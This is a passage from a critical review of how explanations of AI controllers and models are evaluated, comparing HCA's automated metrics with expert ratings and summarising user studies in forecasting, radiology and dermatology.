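HCA already uses re-solving to choose its explanations, so a fair evaluation would apply the re-solving test to every method. Some of LIME's explanations would probably pass. For one heating decision, LIME's explanation mentioned only low temperatures, and Naagarajan and colleagues call it "factually correct but uninformative". HCA adds the forecast and the limit, and people who run greenhouses should judge whether those are worth reading about.

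The test could also expose errors in HCA, which sometimes presents a preventive action as a response to current conditions. Naagarajan and colleagues put the rate of this error at up to 45% for the greenhouse, though they do not specify which decisions the percentage covers. Solving again with a milder forecast would show which of the actions HCA attributes to current conditions were preventive.

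### Do HCA's automated scores match the experts' ratings?

Naagarajan and colleagues scored explanations automatically in two main ways. Answer correctness compares an explanation with a reference answer prepared by people, combining similarity of meaning with overlap of facts. Faithfulness is the share of an explanation's statements supported by the current readings and the solver's output. The table gives both scores for the greenhouse.

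| Method | Answer correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| HCA | 0.478 | 0.312 |
| MPC-XAI (measures how sensitive actions are to inputs) | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| Inverse optimal control (infers the controller's goals from its behaviour) | 0.354 | 0.967 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.086 |
| SHAP | 0.304 | 0.048 |

They defend HCA's low faithfulness as a deliberate choice. A cold forecast can be the true cause of heating, but the metric counts it as unsupported because it is not in the current readings. This objection is reasonable, and adding the forecast to the evidence would address it. Without that change, a faithfulness of 0.312 does not distinguish statements about the forecast from invented ones. The defence is less convincing for the building's heating and ventilation system, where HCA's faithfulness was 0.000, because an explanation would normally mention at least one current reading.

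Answer correctness depends on whether the people who prepared the reference answers knew why the controller acted. Re-solving could provide better references.

Naagarajan and colleagues argue that answer correctness is a valid measure because it has a correlation of 0.782 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's word sequence an explanation reproduces. But two scores that both reward similarity to a reference should correlate, whatever experts think of the explanations. They also claim that the experts' accuracy ratings follow the same order, but they report neither a correlation coefficient nor the other methods' ratings.

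The pairwise comparisons offer slight support, since experts preferred HCA over SHAP by a larger majority than over LIME. This suggests the order HCA, LIME, SHAP, which matches answer correctness, but two rankings of three methods match by chance one time in six. Faithfulness gives the same ranking, so the comparisons cannot show which metric better reflects the experts' views. The metrics disagree about MPC-XAI and inverse optimal control, but the reported comparisons don't include those methods.

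### How unreliable ratings weaken a correlation

Even a published correlation between the metric and the experts' ratings would have been hard to interpret. Random errors in ratings increase their spread without making them rise and fall any more closely with the metric, so they pull the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the metric)

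If we take the alpha of 0.12 as a rough estimate of the reliability of one specialist's accuracy scores, a perfect metric would correlate with those scores at √0.12 ≈ 0.35. It would correlate at 0.70 with the average of all seven specialists' scores, which has an estimated reliability of 0.49.

A weak correlation with such ratings is therefore poor evidence against a metric, though it doesn't support the metric either. Researchers can correct for unreliability by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which would raise a correlation of 0.20 with one specialist's ratings to 0.58. But this panel's reliability estimate is so uncertain that the corrected value is very uncertain too.

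The formula also assumes that the errors in the ratings and the metric are unrelated. If the raters and the metric both favour fluent text, this shared bias can raise the correlation above what accuracy alone would produce. Unreliability matters less when researchers compare whole methods, because each method's score is averaged over many explanations.

### Good explanations that did not help

Researchers cannot check whether an explanation is useful by re-solving the problem, but they can test whether people make better decisions with it. Asking people whether they find the explanation useful does not measure this. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu.

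*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned SHAP values for 60 weeks into short texts. In an earlier study, texts of this kind scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

The same two language models then took the place of human readers and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. They always received the forecast and the data behind it, and in some conditions also an explanation. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

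| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Same task, second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
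| Recognize a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognize an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

None of the accuracy differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. The second experiment also included placebo explanations, which the system had written for a different week. With these, the models were right 45.8% of the time and their average confidence was 3.90. Neither figure differed significantly from the result with real explanations.

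Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raises confidence, whatever its content. Confidence rose by only 0.14 points with real explanations and 0.09 with placebos, and the placebo result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, the explanation did not significantly raise confidence beyond the level reached with the data alone.

The accuracy results also do not rule out a benefit from explanations. The models did slightly better with explanations in three of the first four rows, and the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the fourth row runs from a one-quarter reduction in the odds of a correct answer to more than a fourfold increase.

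The clearest result is the harm in the last row, where readers detected only half as many unreliable forecasts when they had explanations. Lukassen and colleagues had made these forecasts unreliable by falsifying the past consumption figures, lowering them for cold weeks and raising them for warm ones. The explanations correctly described how the forecasting model had used these figures but did not indicate that the figures were implausible. If reliable and unreliable forecasts had been equally common, the explanations would have lowered the readers' overall accuracy from 62.5% to about 57%.

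A controller could cause the same problem. If a faulty sensor reports that a warm greenhouse is cold, an explanation can accurately describe why the controller turned on the heating, yet make a bad decision look sensible. Naagarajan and colleagues list misleading explanations during sensor faults among HCA's risks.

All the study's readers were language models, so it cannot show how people would react. But it illustrates why high agreement that the explanations were good would not have established that they were useful. The placebo texts came from the same system as the real ones and were presumably just as fluent. Raters who saw only the texts could have agreed perfectly that both were clear and plausible, even though the placebos described the wrong week.

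### Explanations that improved decisions

Explanations can help people, though the evidence is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI, and each of the other three saw a different kind of GPT-4 output, either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

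Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those without AI, by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Those who saw the ranked list did not do significantly better than those without AI. The groups with AI found it about equally helpful, so helpfulness ratings alone would not have revealed these differences.

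Part of the gain may have come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave the plain diagnosis, a difference that could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. It was not significant when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this excluded many of the cases where AI could make a difference.

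Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the top diagnosis in the ranked list. But those who saw the plain output followed it 31% of the time in these cases, so the reasoning apparently did not help radiologists catch more errors than the plain output did.

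*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit in skin cancer diagnosis. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures of moles and melanomas with an AI system's predictions, then diagnosed them again with explanations that named suspicious features and showed where they were. Average accuracy, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the pictures a second time.

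Even a clear improvement in task performance does not prove that an explanation's content caused it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. The highlights may simply have made people more willing to follow the AI.

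### Choosing a task for the greenhouse

Guo and colleagues recommend working out how much an explanation could help before testing it. They compare the best performance possible using all the available information to the best performance possible without knowing anything about the individual case. If a greenhouse controller is right 98% of the time, an operator who always accepts its actions is too, so a perfect explanation can add at most two percentage points. If half of the test cases contain a faulty action, always accepting is right only 50% of the time, so an explanation could help much more.

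They also suggest first measuring how well people do without explanations. In a second experiment they reanalysed, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained little relevant information that people had not already used, and none of them raised accuracy by more than about one point.

Naagarajan and colleagues leave studies of operators' performance to future work. Researchers could show operators a series of heating decisions, some caused by a faulty sensor, and ask them whether to accept or override each one. One group would see no explanations, a second would see HCA's, a third would see LIME's, and a fourth would see HCA explanations written for different moments. The researchers would know which sensors were faulty, so they could score every choice without asking a panel. They would still need enough operators to separate the effect of the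 explanations from differences in skill.

Re-solving would still be necessary even if explanations led operators to better decisions. An operator might override a faulty action because a false explanation happened to draw attention to the right sensor, but the same explanation could mislead the next operator who relied on it.
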